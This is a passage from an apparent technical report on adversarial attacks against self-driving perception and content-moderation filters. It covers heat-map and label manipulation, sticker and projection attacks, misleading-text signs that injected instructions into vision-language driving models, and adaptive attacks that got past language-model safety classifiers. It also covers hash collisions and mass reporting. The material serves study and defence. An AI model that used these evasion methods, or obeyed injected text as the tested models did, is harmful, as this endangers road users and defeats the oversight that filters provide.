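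These conditions leave out the moderator's final decision. The framework's *h*(*x*) is the person's own judgement of the input, and for types A.1 to A.3 it normally assumes that this judgement is right. What the seller needs is a wrong decision *after* the moderator has seen the label and the explanation. If *r* is that final decision, the attack succeeds when

*r*(*x′*, *f*(*x′*), *A*(*x′*)) = *y*.

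An explanation that supports the wrong label does not guarantee this result, because the moderator may ignore it. It may also be unnecessary. In the experiment with beer reviews, explanations that were not designed to deceive still made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

### Computing the two attacks

Vadillo and colleagues combine the attacker's two aims in one quantity, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

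*L* = (1 − *λ*) *L*₁ + *λL*₂.

*L*₁ measures how far the model is from giving the label the attacker wants. *L*₂ measures how far the explanation is from the one the attacker has chosen. For a heat map, *L*₂ is the Euclidean distance between the actual and desired maps, i.e. the square root of the sum of their squared differences at every point. For an explanation by prototype, *L*₂ is the average distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and its representations of the training images the attacker wants the explanation to show.

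The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two aims. At *λ* = 0 the explanation has no effect on *L*, which is the S1 attack. In both cases, the attacker can reduce *L* with the step-by-step procedure described earlier.

An altered image that produces both the desired label and the desired explanation would also succeed against an unreviewed system, where the attacker needs only the label. For the same *ε*, the attack against a reviewed system therefore cannot be easier to compute. But explanations may make a reviewer easier to deceive. An expert who saw only the label "bone" might overrule it at once, whereas highlighting on a real piece of bone could give the expert a reason to accept it. Vadillo and colleagues similarly note that explanations allow an attacker to convince an expert that a wrong label is right.

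### The X-ray and dog examples

Vadillo and colleagues illustrate these attacks on two neural networks, using Grad-CAM for the heat maps. The first network, COVID-Net, classifies chest X-rays as Covid-19, other pneumonia or normal, and is right 92.6 per cent of the time. They start with an X-ray that the network correctly labels as Covid-19.

An ordinary attack changed the label to "normal", but it also moved the heat map's highlighting to the centre and right edge of the image, mostly over irrelevant areas. A doctor who saw this might have questioned the label. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary attack does not always disturb the explanation in this way.

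They then controlled the heat map as well. In one version (A.3), they changed the label to "normal" but kept the original map. In another (A.2.1), they paired the label "normal" with even highlighting over both lungs, which suggests that the software examined the lungs and found nothing wrong. The same map would have been of little use with a diagnosis of Covid-19, because it would not have shown where the disease was. They also kept the correct diagnosis but removed the highlighting from the left half of the image (A.1.1), which could lead to the wrong treatment. Finally, they paired the label "normal" with highlighting only outside the relevant areas (A.2.2), so the explanation did not support the label.

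The version with the original heat map might fail in practice, because that map shows the areas that led the network to diagnose Covid-19 and could direct a radiologist to the signs of disease. A map that highlights both lungs evenly looks like the better choice for an attacker.

The second network, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, an image collection, and its first choice is right 74.9 per cent of the time. Vadillo and colleagues altered a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, so that the network labelled it a white wolf, a Labrador retriever or a Kuvasz without changing the heat map. Most people would recognise a dog but could not tell a Great Pyrenees from a Kuvasz, so this is an example of partial expertise.

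Another photograph contained both a dog and a suit. The attack changed the label to "suit" and moved the highlighting to the suit. A reviewer could not call the new label simply false, even though the photograph's official category was the dog's breed. Vadillo and colleagues also made the network label a Labrador as a Doberman. The explanation justified this label with Doberman training pictures that also contained a dog like the Labrador.

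These examples show that an attacker can control a label and a Grad-CAM map separately, but not how often this would deceive anyone. Vadillo and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the explanation method and its settings, and did not measure success rates. Two doctors assessed the altered X-rays, but no group of doctors diagnosed altered and unaltered scans without knowing which was which. Vadillo and colleagues have published their code, so others could run such a test.

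### Changes that people can see

The ivory seller does not need the altered photograph to look identical to the original. If no moderator will see it, the seller can crop the photograph, tint it green or put a thick border around it, provided that buyers still recognise the figure. The limit ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *ε* excludes all of these changes. A more realistic condition is

*D*(*x′*) ≥ *d*,

where *D*(*x′*) measures how much of the intended content reaches its audience and *d* is the least that the attacker will accept. For a spammer, the message still has to contain the offer and a way to reply. Somebody uploading a pirated film needs viewers to be able to follow it, but they might put up with a mirrored picture.

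In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that security researchers who study a set of attack rules should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. They accept examples of future threats but prefer ones based on real events. The rule that people must not notice the attacker's change is hard to justify this way for content filtering, because many attackers there don't need to hide it. A platform that tested its filter only against invisible changes could therefore miss the easiest attacks.

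The argument is weaker for road signs. An attacker could cover a closure sign with a sheet, but human drivers would miss the closure too, and somebody would soon report it. A change that people overlook could stay in place for weeks, so an inconspicuous attack has an advantage even though no person checks the car's individual decisions. How long such an attack lasts depends on who else uses the road, and *ε* is a poor measure of this because drivers may ignore a large patch of dirt or graffiti on a sign, even though it changes many pixels by a large amount.

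### Aims other than a wrong label

The table lists seven aims an attacker may have. Some require a particular kind of error, and others do not require the classifier to be wrong, so "an incorrect output" is also too vague to describe what attackers want.

| Aim | What has to happen | Driving example | Filtering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A real hazard or violation scores below *t* | The car misses a closure sign | The ivory listing stays up |
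| Induced false positive | Something harmless scores *t* or more | The car brakes for a stop sign on a poster | A rival's permitted listing disappears |
| A chosen category | *f*(*x′*) = *y* | The car reads a closure sign as a speed limit | Diet pills pass as food |
| Delay | The right action comes too late | The car hesitates at a junction | A scam stays up until its victims have paid |
| Exhaustion | Many inputs need a person | Many cars ask remote staff for help at once | Borderline posts fill the review queue |
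| A false explanation | *A*(*x′*) = *m*, whatever the label | Engineers overlook a fault | An author receives a misleading reason |
| Information | The attacker learns how the model decides | A tester finds out which signs confuse the car | A seller learns what triggered a removal |

Inducing a false positive often requires a different kind of access from evasion. The ivory seller can freely alter their own photograph but cannot edit a rival's listing. To get the rival's listing removed, the seller would have to act indirectly, perhaps by posting prohibited comments under it or filing false complaints. The usual definition, in which the attacker alters *x* to obtain *x′*, does not cover these methods well.

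An attacker can profit from delay even if the platform eventually makes the right decision. Suppose an advertisement for fake concert tickets gets 1,000 views an hour, and one viewer in 500 pays £50. The fraudster earns £100 if the filter removes the advertisement after one hour, and £600 if it takes six. An evaluation based only on the final decision would count both removals as successes.

Exhaustion makes use of the classifier's caution. Suppose a filter sends a post to moderators when its score lies between a lower threshold *t*₁ and an upper threshold *t*₂. The attacker needs many posts with

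*t*₁ ≤ *s*(*x′*) < *t*₂.

The filter may be right to treat each of these posts as doubtful, so there is no incorrect output to count. In the earlier example of a filter that sends 100,000 posts a day to 139 reviewers, an attacker who adds 20,000 doubtful posts a day takes up the working time of 28 reviewers. If the platform hires nobody, the backlog grows by 20,000 posts a day and after five days equals a full day's work for all 139 reviewers. The San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff in a similar way without any attacker. Vadillo and colleagues assess one input at a time, which would miss this attack because the harm comes from the number of posts.

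The two thresholds also affect evasion. If the moderators see only doubtful posts, the ivory seller can avoid them by getting the score below *t*₁, which is the S1 problem again with a slightly lower target. An attacker has to control the explanation only if the altered input reaches a reviewer. Similarly, an attacker who wants a rival's listing removed can either push its score above *t*₂, so that it is removed automatically, or give it a doubtful score and an explanation that will persuade the moderator.

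### Attacks on explanations in unreviewed systems

Vadillo and colleagues apply S2 to every kind of model, including those that will later run in S1. An attacker may therefore want to falsify an explanation months before the car or filter starts making decisions without review. If engineers use heat maps to decide whether a classifier is ready, a misleading map can hide a fault they would otherwise have corrected.

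The attacker might be a supplier who wants to sell a biased or unreliable model. The altered copies that LIME relies on look different from real inputs, so the supplier can train the model to detect them and apply an innocent rule to them. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built such classifiers, which used race to make decisions about real people while LIME's explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature.

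Vadillo and colleagues distinguish these methods from adversarial examples because the methods change the model rather than its inputs. An engineer who tested only altered inputs would miss the deception. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys more than 50 papers on attacks on explanations and ways to prevent them. It also discusses related attacks on fairness measures, which auditors might use to check the same models.

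The operator may itself be dishonest. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns somebody away and invents a reason. It proves that a user cannot detect the lie from one decision and its explanation, because there is always an acceptable classifier that would have made the same decision for the stated reason. Detecting the lie requires comparing several decisions. Similarly, a user whose post is removed can check whether the stated reason fits the post, but cannot tell from one removal whether the filter applies the same rule to other people.

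In content filtering, one prediction can also pass through several scenarios. The filter removes a post without review (S1). The author, who usually knows nothing about the filter, then reads the reason (S4). If the author complains, a trained moderator may examine the same post and explanation (S5 or S7). An attacker who wants a rival's post to stay down has to plan for all three stages. A false but plausible explanation might discourage the author from complaining, or lead the author to rewrite the wrong sentence, so that the filter removes the new version too.

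Accurate explanations can help attackers too. If the marketplace returned a heat map with each rejected listing, the ivory seller could see which part of the photograph had raised the score and crop it out. Without the map, the seller might have to submit 20 versions of the photograph, each with a different patch hidden, to get similar information. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists six ways attackers use explanations, including to guide such attempts, locate the boundary between two categories and train a copy of the model.

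Withholding explanations gives only partial protection, because an attacker who can see the model's predictions may be able to compute explanations without help. LIME, for example, needs only the scores. According to *SoK*, an obscured counterfactual explanation can reveal less about the boundary between categories, but it is also less useful to people who want to change the outcome. Similarly, a marketplace that refuses to say why it removed a listing makes things harder for honest sellers who misunderstood the rules.

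### How long an attack has to work

An altered image has to fool a content filter only once, unless the platform checks it again later, but an altered road sign has to keep fooling a car's classifier as the car approaches. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour that detects a sign from 100 metres away reaches it in about 3.4 seconds. At ten frames a second, the classifier receives about 34 images of the sign in that time, each from a different distance. The attacker has to get enough of these images misclassified that the car does not respond to the sign in time, but not necessarily all of them.

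A successful attack on a classifier is usually easy to repeat. If the same file always gets the same score, ten copies of the altered photograph will all pass. Human moderators are less predictable. If each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the photograph and they decide independently, the chance that ten moderators all accept it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In practice, their decisions would not be fully independent, because a misleading explanation would influence all of them in the same direction. A moderator who notices the deception can also add the picture to the list of known violations, so that software blocks further copies.

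| | Unreviewed deployment | Deployment with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has to fool | The classifier and any automatic detector of attacks | The classifier and the reviewer, who may also see an explanation |
| How long the attack has to work | In driving, until it is too late for the car to respond; in filtering, until enough people have seen the post | Until the reviewer has decided, and through any later complaint |
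| How far one success can be repeated | The same file works on every copy of the software until the operator changes something; an altered sign works less reliably, because each car sees it differently | Reviewers may decide differently, and one who notices the attack can have copies blocked |
| Who can notice | Nobody can stop the individual decision; affected people, engineers and investigators may notice afterwards | The reviewer can notice before the decision takes effect, and the others afterwards |

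## Testing driving perception and content filters against attack

Stickers on a stop sign can make a neural network mislabel it in most frames of a video, but a car that uses the network may still stop at the sign. Readers therefore cannot learn much from an attack's success rate unless they know how the attack was tested.

The success of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* test, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input affects the output. In a *black-box* test, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A *transfer* attack needs even less access, because the attacker prepares the altered input on a publicly available model and hopes the target makes the same mistake. People outside a car company rarely have the weights of its sign classifier, so a white-box result shows what a very well-informed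 attacker could achieve.

It also matters whether researchers attack a lone model, a complete driving system in a simulator or a product on sale. A complete system contains other software that can make up for the classifier's mistakes. For example, a *tracker* follows each object from one frame to the next.

Researchers need to test a defence with *adaptive* attacks, which take the defence into account. If they only repeat an old attack, a low success rate shows only that the defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

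A wrong label does harm only if it leads to a wrong action, such as driving through a stop sign. Tests also need to compare the rate of wrong actions under attack with the rate without an attack, because some models often choose badly in ordinary scenes.

Companies have no common standard for these tests. Practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) complain that each company uses its own security criteria, which makes their systems hard to compare objectively.

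### Early tests with altered stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing. The network misclassified the sign in all 15 photographs taken from different distances and angles, and in 84.8 per cent of the frames sampled from video taken in a car moving at up to 20 mph. A second network classified the sign as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of 15 photographs and 87.5 per cent of video frames.

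The researchers had built both networks and knew their weights. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so the networks did not have to find it in a street scene. When the cropping was less exact, one network gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in about 70 per cent of images and the other in about 60 per cent, although at least 90 per cent still received some wrong label. The researchers took the pictures with a smartphone on an ordinary car and did not use the labels to control anything.

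A car's software has to find signs as well as identify them, so it uses a *detector*, which draws a box around each object in the full image and labels it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the result stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied classifiers, and that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that its altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition in a commercial car.

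### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined whether such attacks would make a car drive through a stop sign. They printed signs carrying the most effective published attacks, stood them beside a road and filmed them as an approaching car would see them, from 45 metres away down to 4. They then measured the share of frames in which each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. Finally, they ran a complete driving system in a simulator, deleted the sign from the detector's output to match these rates, and let the rest of the software drive at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

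The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames overall. But in ten runs at each speed, the simulated car never crossed the stop line under any of the five attacks.

The reason was the distance at which the attacks worked. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign well when the car was more than 20 metres away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. The car stopped even though the detector produced many incorrect outputs, whereas Vadillo and colleagues assume that an incorrect output is all an attacker needs when no human reviews the system.

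The simulation may have made the attacks look too weak, because it deleted detections at random and independently in each frame. A detector that misses the sign with a probability of 0.7 in each frame would then miss it ten times in a row only 2.8 per cent of the time. But real frames taken a twentieth of a second apart look almost the same, so a detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next.

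The researchers then designed an attack for the whole car, taking account of braking distance and of how large the sign appears from each distance. It raised the rate of violations by around 70 per cent. This presumably means percentage points, since the earlier attacks, designed against a lone detector, had caused no violations in the complete system.

### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues next tested four commercially available car models from best-selling brands. They borrowed or rented the cars, all of which had a driver-assistance feature that recognises signs and displays them to the driver. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which car was which.

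The researchers used three published attacks designed to hide a sign, and prepared each on two public detectors. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Only one of the cars recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of attack, detector and pair. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, it succeeded every time, hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' transfer tests. This also helps explain the 2019 claim, because an attack that always works against one car can fail every time against another.

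Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to keep the car from detecting it throughout the approach, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

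Suppose the approach consists of *m* periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in each period with probability *x*. The chances of success are then

hiding a sign: *x*ᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

With *x* at 50 per cent and five periods, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time and creates a false one 97 per cent of the time. The researchers applied a version of this formula to three attacks on public detectors whose weights the attacker knew. One attack hid the sign in 87.1 per cent of frames on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was 45.1 per cent. For the other two attacks, the figure fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent. These figures are calculated, not measured in road tests, but they suggest that creating a false sign is much easier than hiding a real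 one in this kind of car.

Memory alone cannot explain the results, because the one car that forgot signs resisted every attack, while the car that fell for two of them had a memory. Differences between the public detectors and the manufacturers' software probably mattered too, though nobody outside the companies can examine them.

The low test speed may also have made the attacks more likely to fail. If a sign is visible from 50 metres away, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph. If an attack works 80 per cent of the time in each one-second period, the formula gives it less than a 1 per cent chance at 5 mph but about 44 per cent at 30 mph. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight.

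Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Their estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. The results are even weaker evidence about robotaxis, which have more sensors and use detailed maps. The researchers also didn't refine attacks that failed, whereas a determined attacker could buy the same model of car and try different signs on private land.

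### False obstacles

A driving system can also react to something that is not there. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi et al., 2020) describes driver-assistance systems that mistake projected images for real objects. In the researchers' tests, Tesla's Autopilot braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. They also made a stop sign appear for a fraction of a second in a digital billboard advertisement, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. Both tests showed a product on sale taking a wrong action, which the early sticker tests had not. Tesla has changed its software many times since, so a current car might behave differently.

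Mirrors can fool lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, although lidar might seem safer because a projected picture has no depth. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make the lidar on an electric Kia running Autoware, a free driving system, record obstacles where there were none. As the false obstacle grew, the software changed its label from "unknown" to "car", with a confidence of up to 74 per cent. When the car drove itself at 8 km/h, it stopped in every successful attack, but this result doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Mirrors also made a real traffic cone disappear from the car's map of obstacles.

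An unnecessary stop at 8 km/h is a nuisance, so the researchers simulated a more dangerous case, in which a car braked from about 25 km/h to a standstill in roughly a second. The car behind hit it in all three set-ups they list. These collisions depended on the following car's behaviour as well as on the attack. That car used a simple rule for keeping its distance and reacted late, and a more cautious one might have stopped in time.

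### Attacks that slow perception

Some attacks aim to delay the software's output. *SlowTrack* (2023) explains why the number of objects in view affects a car's computing time. The software compares the detector's proposed boxes with one another to remove duplicates, then compares the remaining boxes with the objects it is already tracking. With *n* boxes and *m* tracked objects, the first step can take up to about *n*² comparisons and the second about *mn*. Each step can therefore take up to about 400 comparisons for 20 boxes and 20 tracked objects, and about a million for 1,000 of each. An attacker can slow the software by making it report many objects that do not exist, although most trackers limit how many they accept.

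*SlowPerception* (2024) proposes a physical attack that slows both detection and tracking. According to the paper, earlier attacks that slowed only the detector did not add enough delay to cause effects such as crashes. Most of them also altered the whole camera image, which someone standing by the road cannot do.

An assessor can convert the added delay into distance travelled. At 30 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second and 13 metres in a full second.

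### Driving systems that use language models

Some newer research systems rely on a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text that can describe the scene, recommend a manoeuvre and give a reason. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such models in a simulator. They placed printed patterns on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway, aiming to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning into a barrier.

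In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs with readable but misleading words to test a small robot car and DriveLM, a driving agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the road. They ran each system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and separately with InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

| System | Attack | Wrong recommendation without attack | With attack |
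|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Printed pattern | 3.8% | 76.0% |
| OmniDrive | Printed pattern | 5.1% | 73.5% |
| LeapVAD | Printed pattern | 6.3% | 75.0% |
| DriveLM with GPT-4o | Misleading words | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM with InternVL | Misleading words | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car with GPT-4o | Misleading words | 4.3% | 88–93% |
| Robot car with InternVL | Misleading words | 17.4% | 42–54% |

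The DriveLM figures come from street images not used to design the signs. InternVL chose what the attacker wanted in a third of those images even without an attack, so the signs added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to attack because it was better at reading. If they are right, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to this attack.

In the robot car test, GPT-4o's written explanation described the obstacle ahead and noted that driving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended going forward because the sign suggested this was safe. An investigator who read this explanation afterwards would see how the attack had worked. The researchers also found that signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mixture of Spanish and English could mislead the model. Using these languages may make an attack less obvious to passers-by.

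All these percentages count recommendations for individual images, as the early stop-sign tests did, and don't show how often a complete car would have crashed. However, the printed patterns misled the models for six to eight sampled frames in a row. The frames were half a second apart, so the errors lasted three to four seconds, too long to correct by combining a few neighbouring frames.

Fernandez and colleagues assumed no access to the models' weights, but needed about 6,000 queries to produce each pattern. Few outsiders could query a commercial car's software that often, so it matters whether a pattern made for one model works on others. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its camouflage patterns caused wrong driving commands in several models, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous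 Driving* (2026) examines the same question for printed patches. The commercial sign tests are a reason for caution, because those attacks had also worked on several research models.

### Attacks on text filters

Early tests of text filters needed far less equipment. In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Anyone could type a sentence into its demonstration page and see the score. Misspelling the insult in one sentence lowered the score from 84 to 20 per cent, although a reader would still understand the insult. The service also gave high scores to sentences that denied an insult, such as a statement that somebody was *not* an idiot.

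This was a black-box attack on a real service. Whether it would have changed a moderation decision depended on the threshold the website used. A site that removed comments scoring above 80 per cent would have let the misspelled version through, but a site with a threshold of 90 per cent would have left up the original too.

A year later, Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues found that all seven hate-speech detectors they tested failed when someone added typos, changed the spacing or inserted harmless words. Platforms can retrain a classifier on text altered in these ways, and a large language model usually handles misspelled words without special training.

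But unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model receives the policy and the post together as text, so it may treat words in the post as instructions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and the misleading road signs in Burbano and colleagues' tests are a physical form of it.

Much of the recent testing concerns filters that screen conversations with AI assistants, also without human review. William Hackett and colleagues (2025) tested six such filters, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and in some cases evaded detection every time. Some of their methods changed only the characters in the text.

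Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences for language models, some of which were filters of this kind. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero, but those tests had mainly measured resistance to attackers who did not adapt. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

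A strong filter can still make attacks much harder. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen questions to its Claude model and the model's answers. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and four participants passed all eight levels within a week.

In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute automated the search for such attacks. Their program received only the filter's decision on whether to flag each attempt, and it eventually got past both Anthropic's classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. It set off many flags along the way, so an operator who looked at all the messages from an account could have noticed an attack that might have been missed by checking each message separately.

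These results may not apply directly to social media. Someone attacking an assistant can disguise a request in a form that the assistant can read but people cannot. A spammer's message has to remain clear to ordinary readers, which rules out some disguises. However, a platform has to screen far more text, so it may use a cheaper, weaker filter. Meta's claim that its language models find 10 per cent more violations than people do does not include a separate figure for posts written to evade them.

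People can also get past a moderation service without designing an attack, by using code words that it already misses. David Hartmann and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services and found that the services often missed hatred expressed in coded language and wrongly flagged many posts that objected to hate speech.

### Image matching

Matching software compares an upload's perceptual hash with the hashes of known images. An attacker can try to prevent a prohibited picture from being matched, or make a harmless picture match a prohibited one.

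Shubham Jain and colleagues (2022) tested the first kind of attack on several hashing methods. Without knowing how a method worked, they could alter more than 99.9 per cent of images to avoid a match while preserving what the picture showed. The software could accept looser matches to catch the altered copies, but the researchers estimated that this would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service.

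False matches became a public issue in August 2021, after Apple announced plans to check photographs on iPhones for known images of child abuse. A programmer extracted the hashing model, NeuralHash, from Apple's software, and within a day others had published pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple replied that the final system would use a different version, a second hash on its servers and human review before any report. The published pairs showed that NeuralHash was weak, but to get an innocent person reported, an attacker would also have had to produce a false match on the second hash and deceive the reviewer. Apple later abandoned the plan.

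Jonathan Prokos and colleagues (2023) showed that attackers could produce both missed and false matches for PhotoDNA and PDQ, two widely used hashing methods. To create a false match, an attacker needs the hash of a prohibited image, and platforms try to keep those hashes secret. A false match does more damage if the platform removes matching pictures automatically than if a person compares the two pictures first.

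### False complaints

An attacker may be able to get someone else's post removed without altering anything. In *mass reporting*, a group of people or fake accounts files many complaints about lawful content, hoping the platform will treat the number of complaints as evidence against it.

In December 2021, Meta described a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Some of its members made accounts that copied a target's profile, then reported the real person as the impostor. In 2022, Meta removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for offences such as hate speech and bullying. Meta did not say in its announcements how many posts or accounts it had wrongly removed because of the complaints, so the campaigns' success rate is unknown.

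Attackers can also use false copyright complaints to get videos removed without fooling a classifier. In 2022 the games company Bungie sued a player who had impersonated its copyright agent and sent YouTube 96 false removal notices. YouTube took down videos by fans and by Bungie itself.

### Repeated attempts and real attacks

Attackers of a filter have the advantage of being able to try again. If each new version of a post has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* independent versions passes is

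1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. The attacker learns the result of each attempt within seconds or minutes, and can then copy the successful version thousands of times. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts may therefore offer little protection unless the platform limits how often people can try.

Someone who alters a road sign has to go to the sign, risks being seen, and learns little beyond whether passing cars react. The attack has to work in whatever light and weather there is when a car arrives. One altered sign could affect every passing car that runs the same software, but repeating the attack elsewhere means altering another sign. Someone attacking a car that is sold to the public could avoid some of these difficulties by buying one and testing on it privately. Robotaxi companies do not sell their cars, so an attacker would have to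 experiment on public roads.

These difficulties may explain why so few attacks on vehicles are known. Nassi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the attacks researchers had proposed against driver assistance had "not yet been encountered in the wild", and gave the risk of exposure as a reason. There still appears to be no well-documented case of someone deliberately using an altered sign or a false object to make a deployed car crash.

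People have also interfered with robotaxis in simpler ways that don't require a classifier to make a mistake. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, where a cone is a good reason for a car to stop. In 2025 Riley Walz, a programmer in the same city, got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to one dead-end street at the same time.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried anything more sophisticated. Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs even when nobody was attacking them, so a company might record a successful attack as another recognition error. Investigators could check for tampering only if they had the camera images or reached the sign before somebody cleaned or replaced it.

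Attacks on filters, by contrast, happen every day. For decades, spammers have rewritten messages to get past filters. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions of the gunman's video, which users had cropped, re-recorded or otherwise edited. Some of these users may not have meant to evade the filter, but the matching software could miss each new version. Platforms can count the versions they catch and use them to improve the filter, but they cannot directly count the ones they miss, so this long record does not reliably show how often attacks succeed.

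## Setting thresholds and the action taken when the classifier is unsure

Even when no one reviews a classifier's individual decisions, people choose in advance how certain it must be before the system acts, and what the system does otherwise. A content filter may apply the same threshold 100 million times a day, so a badly chosen threshold can do more harm than any single moderator could.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

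Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *F* the cost of removing a harmless post (a false positive) and *M* the cost of leaving up a violation (a miss). Removing the post costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and leaving it up costs *pM*. Removal is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

This is a special case of a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the category with the lowest expected cost. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The filter should then remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even if the post is probably harmless. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive is four times as costly as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8.

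An assessor can also work backwards from a threshold to the relative harm it assigns to each error. A threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. A platform that removes posts only above 0.95 therefore treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, even if nobody chose that ratio.

The loss from each error is the extra loss compared with acting correctly. In the earlier example of a driver and a possibly closed ramp, pulling over had a loss of 5 and entering a closed ramp had a loss of 100. A needless stop therefore adds a loss of 5 and a miss adds 95 (100 − 5), so the driver should pull over whenever the chance of a closure exceeds 0.05.

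*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold when misclassification costs differ from case to case. Braking hard for a possible obstacle is riskier with a lorry close behind, so the threshold for doing so should be higher. In content filtering, a larger audience makes both a wrongful removal and a missed violation worse. If it raises both costs in the same proportion, the threshold should stay the same.

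### Calibrating the scores

The formula needs a probability, but a neural network's score may not be one. A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the posts that score 0.1 break the rules. Suppose only 2 per cent of them do. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 will then remove 49 harmless posts for every violation at that score, rather than the nine the operator had accepted. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns that a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee error rates if the probabilities are overconfident.

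To calibrate a filter, people label a sample of posts, and engineers fit a curve that converts each score into the share of violations at that score. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten violations, too few to fit either curve well. The operator can instead sample high-scoring posts more heavily and correct for this when fitting the curve.

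Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of harmless and violating posts. Violations are much rarer in a real stream, so the classifier's scores are far too high there. *Classifier Calibration* corrects for this by moving the threshold. If the ratio of violations to harmless posts was *r* in training and is *r′* in use, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold moves from 0.5 to *r*/(*r* + *r′*). With *r* = 1 and *r′* = 1/999, the new threshold is 0.999. If missing a violation is nine times as bad as removing a harmless post, it is about 0.991. An operator who instead used 0.1, the correct threshold for calibrated scores in that case, would remove a very large number of harmless posts.

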